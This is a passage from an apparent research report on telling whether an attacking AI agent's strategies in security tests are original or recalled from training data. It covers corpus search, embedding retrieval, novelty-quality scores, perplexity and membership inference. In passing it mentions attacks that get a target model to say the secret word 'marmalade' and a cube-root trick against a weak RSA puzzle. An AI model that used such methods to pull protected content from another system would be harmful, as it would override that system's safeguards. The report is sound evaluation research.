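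Nonsense also lacks close matches in the corpus, so the researchers compared only acceptable answers across three tasks: school maths problems (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and rewriting. The maths answers stayed closest to the corpus, probably because there are few ways to write out a correct solution. We should expect the same of standard security puzzles, where a high similarity score may reflect the small number of possible solutions rather than recall.

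The comparison between tasks is shaky, however, because the human baseline also changed. When Davydov and colleagues replaced TruthfulQA's reference answers with other approved answers, the scale of the scores changed, but most differences between models kept their direction. The filter also meant models were compared on different questions. The smaller SmolLM2 base model solved 40 maths problems, while the larger instruction-tuned one solved 649.

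The instruction-tuned models usually scored lower than the base models, which Davydov and colleagues take as a gain in novelty. But the larger SmolLM model showed no such gain on maths, and on rewriting its instruction-tuned version was closer to the corpus than its base version at lengths up to 250 tokens. Model size had no consistent effect. The smaller SmolLM2 models were more novel on maths and TruthfulQA, but the smaller base model was less novel when it wrote without an opening.

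The search also left out the post-training data. When asked how many people were in its family, the larger instruction-tuned SmolLM2 model replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This answer scored 0.52, which counts as very novel, but Davydov and colleagues note that fine-tuning explicitly teaches this kind of reply.

Lu and colleagues found the opposite effect in older models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on exact matches and by 9% when near-verbatim matches also counted. They suspect the models picked up phrasing that people like. Both results may be right, because a model could use more stock phrases while moving further from any particular document. The studies also used different models, tasks and corpora.

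Scores for single answers can be misleading. One maths problem asks how long a car travelling at half of 60 miles per hour takes to cover 480 miles. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the larger SmolLM2 model both divided 480 by 30 and explained it in nearly the same two sentences, but the base model's answer scored 1.31 and the instruction-tuned model's scored 0.73. The strategy was the same, so the difference must come from small details of wording or format. Davydov and colleagues intend the scores for comparing groups of outputs and warn against using them to make claims about provenance.

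### When the search finds no close match

Failing to find a close match doesn't show that an attack is novel, partly because the search may have missed one. Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 chunks were enough and found that the best match after rescoring usually came from the first 20. This suggests that a somewhat longer list would add little, but it doesn't show that GIST retrieved the right chunks, because ColBERTv2 rescores only the chunks GIST retrieved.

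Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, show that a search for reworded ideas can miss many of them if it checks too few of the closest matches. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data for "semantic duplicates" of programming problems, which are training examples that pose the same task or supply the key insight in other words. For problems from the competition site CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate only 28.4% of the time, but 75.9% of the problems had a duplicate among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset. Someone who read only the closest match would therefore have missed the duplicates of almost half of the problems. The best exact-overlap filter caught only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

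Embeddings also tend to reflect surface details. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) took 500 competition maths problems and searched a collection of 117,088 for a version of each with the same mathematics in different words. The collection also contained decoys with similar wording but different mathematics.

| Embedding model | Disguise | Right problem ranked first | Right problem in the top ten |
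|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Light | 12.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini | Heavy | 0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | Light | 8.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen | Heavy | 0% | 21.0% |

In one case, a copy of the problem with a single inequality sign reversed came first, with a similarity of 0.860. The true equivalent, which used different variable names, came fourth with 0.821. (The abstract puts the right problem in the top ten "nearly always", but this is true only of the light disguise.)

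The decoys make this an unusually hard test, but Rashid and Kellis saw the same tendency in ordinary transcripts of an agent doing household tasks in a simulated home, such as heating an object and putting it away. They used three embedding models to search 336 transcripts for one that followed the same procedure with a different object and container. The models were right 6.8% to 11.0% of the time, while a random pick would have been right 14.1% of the time. When a transcript with the same object also counted, the models were right 50% to 75% of the time. They were apparently matching the names of things. If attack transcripts behave the same way, the models could rate two unrelated attacks on one program as more similar than two uses of the same technique on different programs.

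A close match can therefore be wrong as well. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so 15% to 40% were not. When they fine-tuned a model on close matches that weren't duplicates, its scores on a set of reasoning puzzles barely changed, so training on text about the same topic evidently isn't equivalent to training on the method itself.

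Embedding models also struggle to distinguish correct code from nearly identical code with a bug. The search pool in *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) contains correct programs for 939 tasks, along with up to four copies of each that have one small bug. The best embedding model always placed a correct program in the top ten, but it ranked one first only 33.1% of the time. This matters less for provenance than for writing software, because a write-up with a bug in its script still exposes the model to the technique. It does matter when a small difference decides which technique works. For example, a program that pads its messages before encrypting them may look almost identical to one that doesn't, but the cube-root trick works only on the second.

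Even a perfect search for similar passages could miss the sources of a strategy that the model assembled from several documents. Suppose an attacking model wins the marmalade guessing game by halving the list of possible answers with each question. It may have learned the game from a page about children's parties and the halving from an algorithms textbook. Neither source resembles the whole conversation, so the attack would be scored as novel.

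If a strategy combines steps from two pages, searching for each step separately could find both pages, but it wouldn't show whether the combination is original. Sources can also be scattered across many pages. To account for half the words in a few paragraphs of fiction, Lu and colleagues needed 13 web documents on average for text by models and 41 for text by people.

### An index for attack transcripts

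An index built for attacks should store techniques separately from the write-ups that describe them, because the embedding of a CTF write-up mixes the method with the target's name and the puzzle's story. A technique entry would contain only the method, for example "check whether the remainder step changed anything, and if not, take the root". Kohar and Krishnan try something similar for household tasks in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025). They compare embeddings of raw actions with embeddings of summaries in which a language model has replaced each object with a general term, such as "heating appliance" for a microwave.

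Only 78 of the 336 transcripts were summarized because summarizing all of them would have cost too much. An evaluator working with a pretraining corpus would first have to select which documents to summarize. Choosing only those about computer security would keep the cost down, but it would leave out documents on other subjects, such as the page about children's parties.

To compare scripts, the evaluator needs an embedding model trained on code, and should search with both the agent's commands and its explanations. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a benchmark for code search, two such models scored much lower when finding code from a description than when finding a description from code. Keyword search is still useful alongside embeddings. *MediaWiki Code2Code Search* (2026) reports that embeddings had the biggest advantage when the query and the target shared no distinctive words, but that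 vocabulary common to a field could lead them to irrelevant functions.

To catch strategies assembled from existing parts, the evaluator can split the transcript into steps and search for each one. Similarly, *HyperSkill* (2026), a memory system for agents, uses a language model to divide each new task into subtasks, then retrieves earlier runs that match either a subtask or the whole task.

Someone then has to check whether the retrieved documents use the same method, and language models can do part of this work. Rashid and Kellis asked three models to pick the best of the ten retrieved candidates. In household transcripts, this closed 43% to 76% of the gap between how often the right item came first and how often it was in the top ten. In maths, the range was 5% to 63%, and one model did noticeably better on famous competitions, perhaps because it recognized the problems. People should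 therefore check a sample of the verdicts, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with 190 pairs. Their judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed 30% of the partial matches for CodeForces.

The evaluator also needs to know how often the whole system fails. One way to find out is to take strategies that are definitely in the corpus, rewrite them with new targets and new wording, and count how many the index finds. Suppose the evaluator starts out 80% sure that the corpus contains a certain strategy, and the index finds 90% of the rewritten test cases. If a search for the strategy then finds nothing, the probability that the corpus contains it falls to

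(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 29%

This assumes that the index never reports a match for a strategy that isn't there. If the index finds 55% of the test cases, about the rate at which the Gemini model ranked heavily disguised maths problems in its top ten, the probability falls only to 64%. At the Qwen model's rate of 21%, it is still 76%, so the failed search barely changes the evaluator's estimate.

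## Separating creative text from text that is merely unusual

Exact search and search by meaning both measure how far a text is from the corpus, and nonsense is usually further away than good work. A measure of creativity therefore needs a second term that is low for nonsense. Researchers who study stories and poems use a quality rating. For attacks, the obvious substitute is whether the attack succeeds, although a lucky or copied attack can also succeed.

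### Why random output looks novel

In the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test designed for people, participants list ten nouns that are as different as possible. The score is the average distance in meaning between the words. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, gave the task to a range of language models and compared them with a program that drew nouns at random from WordNet, a database of English words. No family of models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature.

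People's scores on this test correlate with their scores on other creativity tests, presumably because people rarely pick their answers at random from a dictionary. An evaluator can't assume that a program also rarely does this.

Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word. The ten nouns must be related to the cue as well as different from each other. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The researchers use random nouns, which have nothing to do with the cue, to set the minimum relatedness a list must reach. On this version of the test, smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and scored lower for novelty.

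Ranking attacks by n-novelty alone has the same weakness as the original task, since a string of random commands would come near the top.

### Combining originality and quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, proposed a score that is high only when a text is both original and good. The final version of the paper is *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2026). The score is a harmonic mean:

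novelty = 2 × O × Q / (O + Q)

The score is the harmonic mean 2OQ/(O + Q), where O is the share of the text's n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data and Q is a quality rating between 0 and 1. A text with O = 0.60 and Q = 0.90 scores 1.08/1.50 = 0.72. A text with O = 0.95 and Q = 0.10 scores 0.19/1.05 = 0.18.

| Text | O | Q | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
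| Good and fairly original | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Original nonsense | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Good but mostly copied | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The harmonic mean is stricter than the product that Kim and Runco proposed, which with equal weights would give the nonsense a score of 0.31. But the harmonic mean gives nonsense and copying the same score, so an evaluator should also report O and Q separately.

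Padmakumar and colleagues score each text before averaging, and this order also matters. Suppose half of a model's attacks are copies of working scripts (O = 0, Q = 1) and the other half are original attacks that fail (O = 1, Q = 0). O and Q each average 0.5, but every attack scores 0.

They tested OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, an instruction-tuned version of the larger one, and two Pythia models. Each model completed 250 children's stories, wrote 250 lines of poetry to order, and solved 250 practical problems with everyday objects. GPT-4o rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.62 with human ratings, depending on the task. This table gives the average novelty for 5-grams:

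| Task | Reference answers | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.503 | 0.477 | 0.547 |
| Poetry | 0.363 | 0.258 | 0.594 |
| Everyday objects | 0.728 | 0.434 | 0.560 |

The reference answers come from the datasets that supplied the prompts. Padmakumar and colleagues concluded that models write less novel text than people. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so the first row compares models with other models. The final version of the paper limits the claim to "some base LLMs".

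On the practical problems, OLMo-7B's answers fell short of the reference answers mostly in quality. They averaged 0.46 for quality, compared with 0.91 for the reference answers, and 0.52 for originality, compared with 0.60. The two OLMo sizes also differed mostly in quality on this task, which rose from 0.28 in the smaller model to 0.46 in OLMo-7B, while originality hardly changed.

The final version adds the OLMo-2 family and finds that larger model size and post-training both raise novelty by improving quality. Replacing OLMo 7B with OLMo-2 7B, a better base model of the same size, raised novelty by improving originality instead.

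Raising the temperature of OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2.0 made its text steadily more original, but past a certain point quality fell so much that the combined score for originality and quality fell too. The best temperature differed between tasks.

The researchers also asked the instruction-tuned model for unusual answers and tried denial prompting, in which GPT-4o lists the ideas used in an answer and the next prompt forbids them. Both methods raised novelty slightly on stories and poetry, but on the practical problems they reduced novelty and lowered quality from 0.62 to about 0.55. An attacking model may react the same way when an evaluator forbids the strategies it has already used, because it may run out of workable ideas before it runs out of new wording.

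### What professional writers judged creative

Saakyan and colleagues recruited 26 professional writers as expert readers, through creative writing programmes and a freelancing site, instead of using GPT-4o's ratings as a cheaper substitute. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker* and summarized each in one sentence. OLMo (7 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (32 billion) then each wrote 25 new passages from the summaries. Both models' training data is public, so the researchers could measure n-gram novelty against the data each model was trained on.

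Three writers read each passage, in which the researchers had highlighted about half of the expressions. The writers judged whether each highlighted expression was novel, made sense and fit its context, and it counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. They could also highlight other expressions they found creative. Together with a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, this produced 8,618 annotations of 2,783 different expressions.

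To score n-gram novelty, Saakyan and colleagues calculated a perplexity from counts in the corpus. For each token, infini-gram finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus, then counts how often this token comes next. If a run occurs 1,000 times and "root" follows it 250 times, "root" gets a probability of 0.25. The perplexity of an expression with N tokens is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

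Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4. A high value means that the corpus seldom continues in this way. The calculation doesn't use the model that wrote the passage, so it doesn't measure how unlikely that model was to produce the expression.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a creative judgment change with perplexity:

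log-odds(creative) = −3.29 + 0.67z + source + writer + passage

Here z is the log perplexity, in standard deviations above the mean. The source term is 0 for human text and about −0.6 for each OLMo model. The last two terms account for differences in how strict the writers are and in how much creative material each passage contains.

The odds that an expression is judged creative roughly double when its perplexity rises by one standard deviation. In human text, for a typical writer and passage, the chance of a creative judgment rises from 3.6% at average perplexity to 6.8% one standard deviation above it. N-gram novelty therefore predicts creativity, but even very novel expressions are unlikely to be creative.

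The raw figures support this. In the most novel quarter of expressions, about 91% of judgments were not "creative", and 79% of the distinct expressions were not called creative by any writer. Conversely, of the 605 expressions that at least one writer found creative, about 25% had below-average perplexity and 8% were in the lowest quarter.

A writer praised one of these low-scoring expressions, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", as vivid and foreboding. GPT-5's description of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" had one of the highest perplexities in the study, but it didn't make sense in context.

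The 91% figure needs careful interpretation. For this analysis, Saakyan and colleagues enlarged the data to about 15,700 judgments and counted an expression outside the original highlights as not novel whenever a writer had read it and left it unmarked. Many of the negative judgments therefore mean only that a writer didn't highlight the expression, and the writer may have overlooked a good phrase.

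The writers also agreed less than it appears from the paper's statistics. Their agreement score for novelty was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. But they marked only about 7% of the highlighted expressions as novel, and people who marked 7% at random would score about 0.74, because they would nearly always agree on "not novel". The score for whether an expression fits its context was 0.72, and random marking would give about 0.71. The study is better evidence that novelty and creativity differ than a guide to which phrases are creative.

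In the human passages, high perplexity had no detectable effect on whether an expression made sense in context. In OLMo-2's passages, each extra standard deviation of perplexity cut the odds that an expression made sense by about 38%, and OLMo's passages showed a smaller drop. Rare wording from these models was thus more likely to be a mistake, so a novelty threshold that works for human text may let through more errors in model text.

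In the follow-up, the odds of an expression being judged creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human writers, much like the odds for the OLMo models. Each of the two models wrote only five passages, working from one-sentence summaries. The human passages were edited fiction from a leading magazine, so the result does not show how the models compare with ordinary human writers.

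### Can a model do the judging?

Expert readers are slow and expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could find the expressions that the writers had called novel. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's picks that were right and the share of the writers' picks that it found. GPT-5, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 41.3 out of 100, while random picks scored 9.6. The writers agreed so little with each other that nobody could have come near 100.

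GPT-5 did much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, scoring 13.5 against 2.3 for random picks. The other frontier models had similar trouble, and fine-tuning on the writers' judgments did not close the gap. This weakness is a problem because the second term is meant to catch text that is novel but doesn't work.

GPT-5's novelty counts still helped predict expert readers' preferences on new material. In 450 comparisons between imitations of famous authors, the readers tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 had found more novel expressions per word. The Creativity Index, which measures overlap with web text, predicted their choices almost as well. The paper favours the model judge, but the difference is too small to show which measure predicts better.

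Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared measures in three fields, using a set of creative examples and a set of uncreative ones in each. The first number in each pair below is the average for the creative set. They average the components of the Creativity Index instead of adding them, so its maximum here is 1. The judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models they tried.

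| Field | Creative and uncreative examples | Creativity Index | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots | Human and model-written | 0.72 and 0.53 | 2.69 and 2.02 |
| Problem-solving | Unconventional and conventional uses of objects | 0.76 and 0.75 | 3.02 and 2.60 |
| Research | Accepted and rejected papers | 0.71 and 0.71 | 2.84 and 2.85 |

The problem-solving examples are the closest to attacks, because each solution uses the available tools to reach a practical goal. Lu, Liu and colleagues had rephrased both sets in the same style, so the sets differed mainly in method. The Creativity Index could not detect that difference. The judge did better, but about 20% of its verdicts contradicted each other when the researchers asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional".

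They also tried using the judge to filter for novelty and quality together, passing only plots that scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the 150 human plots and none of the 150 model-written ones passed, so the filter's accuracy was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. The strict cut-off probably caused the low accuracy, since the judge's average ratings did differ between the two sets. A similar filter for research papers was 54% accurate, and there the average ratings were practically identical.

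However, the labels are rough. The researchers matched accepted and rejected papers for soundness and presentation, but a conference can still reject a creative paper. Annotators who saw pairs of examples from the three fields agreed with the labels 73% of the time. Mislabeled papers may therefore partly explain the judge's failure on research papers.

### From literary quality to successful attacks

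Attacks are easier to evaluate than stories because an evaluator can often check the result without asking anyone's opinion, for example by seeing whether the target revealed the word "marmalade". One simple option is to put this result directly into the harmonic mean, with Q = 1 for success and Q = 0 for failure.

Every failed attack then scores 0, and every successful one scores 2O/(1 + O), which depends only on how new its wording is. If the agent renames the variables in the copied cube-root script so thoroughly that no 10-gram matches the corpus, the script still works, so O and Q are both 1 and it gets a perfect novelty score. An agent that looks up the flag and presents it in newly written prose would also score well.

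Luck is easier to deal with than copying. Suppose the target outputs "marmalade" in 10% of ordinary conversations. An attacking model that makes 20 attempts, none of which makes the word more likely, still has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the evaluator keeps only successful transcripts, the lucky attempt will look like a strategy, and possibly a very original one. To check for luck, the evaluator can repeat the same strategy many times on fresh copies of the target and compare its success rate with the 10% rate in ordinary conversations.

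Repeating an attack does not show whether the model copied it, because a textbook attack also works every time on a vulnerable target. If anything, a quality term based on reliability would give published techniques higher scores, because other people have already tested them.

Keeping only the successes can also distort comparisons between models. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. By that standard, models trained on human preferences produced more diverse content than models without this training because more of their outputs passed the threshold, even though their wording was less varied. Similarly, suppose one attacking model succeeds 60 times with 12 different strategies, and another succeeds 10 times with 8. The first may have more successful strategies only because it succeeds more often.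 Comparing equal numbers of successes would be fairer, but it still wouldn't show whether the strategies were in the training data.

A success filter also discards sensible attacks that fail because the target is resistant. A security engineer could still judge whether a failed attack made sense and suited its target. It would be risky to have a model make this judgment without testing it first, given GPT-5's results on expressions that didn't fit their context.

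The fiction results don't validate any measure for security work. Saakyan and colleagues chose fiction partly because it doesn't have to be factually correct, whereas an attack depends on facts about its target. A sentence's creativity also depends largely on its wording, but an attack written in ordinary code can still be original. An evaluator therefore can't use the 91% figure to estimate what share of unusual-looking attacks are unoriginal.

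A comparable study for security would give experienced engineers transcripts of successful and failed attacks, some using techniques known to be in the training data. Several engineers would rate each technique separately for whether it makes sense, suits the target and surprises them. The researchers would need to check first that the engineers agree more often than they would by chance, and then whether any automatic score predicts their ratings. Even a score that predicted the ratings well would predict only what surprises engineers, who may never have read an obscure write-up that the model trained on.

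## Does fluency show that a model has seen something before?

"Fluency" can mean several things, and some are better evidence than others that a model has seen an attack before. If carrying out an attack smoothly were a reliable sign of this, an evaluator could detect recall from the transcript without searching any training data.

Fluency can mean low perplexity, which is a sign that the text was easy for the model to predict. It can also mean confident prose, such as an agent's statement that the RSA puzzle has a textbook weakness, or a correct first attempt without exploration, such as taking the cube root immediately instead of first trying to factor 187.

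Confident prose is the weakest evidence that a model has seen something before. Developers can use post-training to make a model hedge or sound certain without changing what it has read about RSA. A model can also recommend taking the cube root just as confidently when the ciphertext is 29, where that method fails. Even an explicit claim to recognize a puzzle needs support, such as the correct flag that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced after calling a challenge "well-known".

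### Model perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score a text of N tokens, an evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Saakyan and colleagues used the same formula for fiction, but took the probabilities from counts in a corpus rather than from a model.

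A text's perplexity depends on what comes before it. Suppose an agent opens a web page and copies a script from it. The script will have very low perplexity because the page is in the model's context, even if the script was never in its training data. Someone relying on the perplexity score could easily mistake this copying for recall from training.

The score also depends on which model calculates it. A model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, because it chose the tokens using those same probabilities. If an evaluator scores an agent's messages with the agent's own model, nearly all of them will score as fluent, including any original ones.

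### How much fluency should change an estimate

The strength of the evidence depends on how often fluency occurs in both seen and unseen cases. Bayes' rule combines the two rates into a likelihood ratio:

odds of exposure after = odds before × P(fluent | seen) / P(fluent | unseen)

Suppose that 90% of attacks a model has seen before are fluent, and so are 60% of attacks it hasn't seen. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so an evaluator who was 50% sure that the model had seen an attack should be 60% sure after learning that the attack is fluent.

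The 60% matters more than the 90%. To go from 50% to 95% confidence that the model has seen an attack, the evaluator needs a likelihood ratio of 19. Fluency could provide that ratio only if at most about 5% of unseen attacks were fluent, even if every seen attack were.

With the same invented figures, a lack of fluency is stronger evidence than fluency. It occurs in 10% of seen cases and 40% of unseen ones, so observing it lowers the probability of exposure from 50% to 20%.

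### Evidence that exposure makes text easier to predict

Training on text makes it more predictable to the model. Merrill and colleagues had the largest Pythia model predict 5,000 documents from the Pile's validation set. They looked at tokens whose preceding n − 1 tokens occurred together in the training data, and compared those that completed an n-gram found there with those that did not. For n-grams longer than 10 tokens, the loss was about half as high when the whole n-gram was in the training data. The loss was also lower for n-grams that occurred there more often.

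Exposure may not explain the whole difference. If a phrase occurs many times in the Pile and a certain token never follows it, that token is probably an odd choice, and a model trained on other text would also give it a low probability. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that training n-grams may be easier to predict for other reasons, but they doubt this matters much.

Planting text at random avoids the problem. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of a family of models. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the planted texts were no simpler on average than the ones left out.

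The table gives the AUC for separating the two groups by loss alone, using a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. The AUC is the chance that a random planted text has a lower loss than a random text that was left out. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Copies in training | Passages from unpopular books | Biographies | Test questions |
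|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Low loss is an excellent sign that a model has seen a text if the training data contains 64 copies of it, but almost useless if it contains only one. Evaluators can usually find a much-copied script with an ordinary web search, so they need more help with text that appears once, such as an obscure blog post.

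The size of the corpus and when the texts appear in training also matter. The same number of copies produced weaker signs of memorization in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. When Wei and colleagues planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model no longer showed signs of having memorized them. A model can therefore have trained on a write-up and still predict it no better than a new one.

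Memorizing one version of a text also doesn't guarantee that a model can use another. Models trained on reworded biographies could supply the personal details, but a model trained on paraphrased test questions couldn't answer the original questions. For one set of language puzzles, models did worse on planted questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. An agent that memorized a CTF write-up might similarly struggle with a rewritten version of the puzzle, and its lack of fluency would then wrongly suggest that it had never seen the write-up.

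### Why unseen text can be fluent

Some text, such as a software licence or a block of standard imports, is easy to predict because there are few ways to write it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured the share of 7-grams in held-out documents from the Pile that also occurred in its training portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 39.3% for arXiv papers and 76.9% for GitHub code.

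Attack scripts are code, so even a script the model has never seen will probably consist mostly of familiar short sequences of tokens. That alone will make its perplexity low.

General skill has the same effect. A model that understands RSA and Python can predict much of a correct cube-root script from the first few lines, because the task limits what the rest can be. It can do this without having seen the script, just as a chess player can often predict a strong opponent's next move in a new position.

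Fluency could become weaker evidence as models improve, since a better model will predict more unseen text well. But larger models also memorize more. In the Hubble experiments, memorization became measurable after fewer copies in the 8-billion-parameter models than in the 1-billion-parameter models. Whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls depends on which effect is larger, so an evaluator can't assume that a ratio measured on an old model holds for a new one.

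Predictable text can even be creative, like the low-perplexity expressions that Saakyan and colleagues' writers admired.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest test checks whether the model's loss on the text is below a threshold. Text that is easy to predict also has a low loss, so researchers have tried several corrections. In the table, L is the loss under the model being tested, and a low score suggests that the text was in the training data.

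| Test | Score | What it tries to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L | Nothing |
| Compression | L / compressed size of the text | Repetitive text is easy to predict |
| Reference model | L − loss under another model | Some text is easy for any model |
| Neighbours | L − average loss of slightly altered copies | Similar wording may be equally easy |
| Min-K% | Average loss of the least likely tokens | Most tokens are easy, whether seen or not |

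The compression test uses zlib, a common program for shrinking files. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on two passages of 400 characters. The first is a repetitive list that shrinks to 100 bytes, and the second is ordinary prose that shrinks to 250. Dividing loss by compressed size gives scores of 0.010 and 0.004. The prose seems more likely to have been in the training text, because repetition can't explain its low loss.

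However, zlib detects only repetition within the passage. A software licence isn't especially repetitive, so this test would not correct for the same licence appearing in millions of files.

A reference model can correct for that. If the tested model and the reference model both have a loss of 0.2 on the licence, the difference is 0. If they have losses of 0.5 and 1.4 on an exploit script, the difference is −0.9, which suggests that something in the tested model's training, but not in the reference model's, made the script easier to predict. The test works only if the reference model is otherwise similar and has not trained on the script. Duan and colleagues found such models hard to find, since most developers collect text from the same web.

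They tried all five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Across the whole Pile, the best AUC for the largest model was 0.558, from the reference-model test. No test reached 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub, where the AUC went as high as 0.72. They attribute the low scores to the size of the corpus, models seeing most texts only about once, and the overlap between seen and unseen documents.

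### Why earlier tests looked better

Some earlier studies had reported much higher scores, often by comparing texts from before and after a model's training data ended. But old and new texts also differ in other ways. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. Using only the words each article contained, and no language model, a simple classifier found 94.7% of the old articles while mislabelling 5% of the new ones.

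An evaluator comparing old CTF write-ups with new ones could make the same mistake. The new write-ups will mention newer tools and software versions, and a model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. A write-up published after the model's release is still a useful control, but the evaluator has to match it to the older one in subject, length and difficulty.

Wang and colleagues built a fairer comparison from saved copies of the Pythia models. The training text was in random order, so the text used just after a copy was saved differs from the earlier text only in that the copy wasn't trained on it. On this benchmark, six published tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than chance. With 1,000 texts in each group, though, the benchmark could easily have missed a very small effect.

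The stronger tests use many reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 small models on random halves of a web-text dataset. Some reference models were trained on a given text and others were not, so the researchers could check which group the tested model resembled. Even with 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It reached 0.797 for a model trained for ten passes over its data.

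They also looked at the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training text. Only 713 of them were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The likelihood ratio for these texts was about 2.5.

None of those 713 texts was easy to extract from the model. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. For the easiest text, someone would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting it. So even when a test correctly detects that a model has seen a text, the model won't necessarily repeat it in a transcript.

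### The effect of a single exposure

The most precise measurement so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. To choose these, they paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair at random. The official model's training differed only in the replaced text, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

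The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and neither document had been found in the earlier training data. A single exposure lowered the loss by an average of 0.0221, which would reduce a perplexity of 10 to about 9.8.

The effect was consistent but far too small to identify individual documents by loss alone, which had an AUC of 0.519. With the official model as the reference, the AUC rose to 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the seen ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of 3.8, and what it implies depends heavily on the starting probability:

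| Share of candidates that the model saw | Share of flagged documents that it saw |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

Repetition made detection easier here too. The test caught 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The last few figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level.

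Much of the effect faded during training. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their original advantage by the end. Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the official post-training stages, after which 89% of the remaining average effect was still present.

Loss on arXiv papers that the model never saw fell by 0.0421, almost twice the 0.0232 that the researchers attribute to seeing a particular paper. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the fluency claim. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, so the model had probably become better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Similarly, if a developer adds thousands of CTF write-ups to a model's training data, write-ups the model hasn't seen will also become easier to predict, and an evaluator could mistake this for exposure to a particular solution.

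### Near-copies and paraphrases

Tests for exact membership are also unreliable when the training data contains near-copies. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia model on news articles, which often appear on several sites with small changes, and then tested whether particular articles had been in the fine-tuning data. The test gave a false positive about 1% of the time when the data contained neither the article nor a near-copy, but 99.7% of the time when it contained only a near-copy.

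The likelihood ratio for the exact article fell to 1 from about 62, so a positive result no longer distinguished between the article and its near-copy. The 99.7% comes from a test calibrated separately for each article. With one threshold for all articles, the error rate was 61%.

This mistake matters a great deal in a copyright case about one particular article. It matters less for attack strategies. When the test wrongly reports that a model trained on a particular write-up, the model has often trained on a lightly edited version, so it has still seen the technique.

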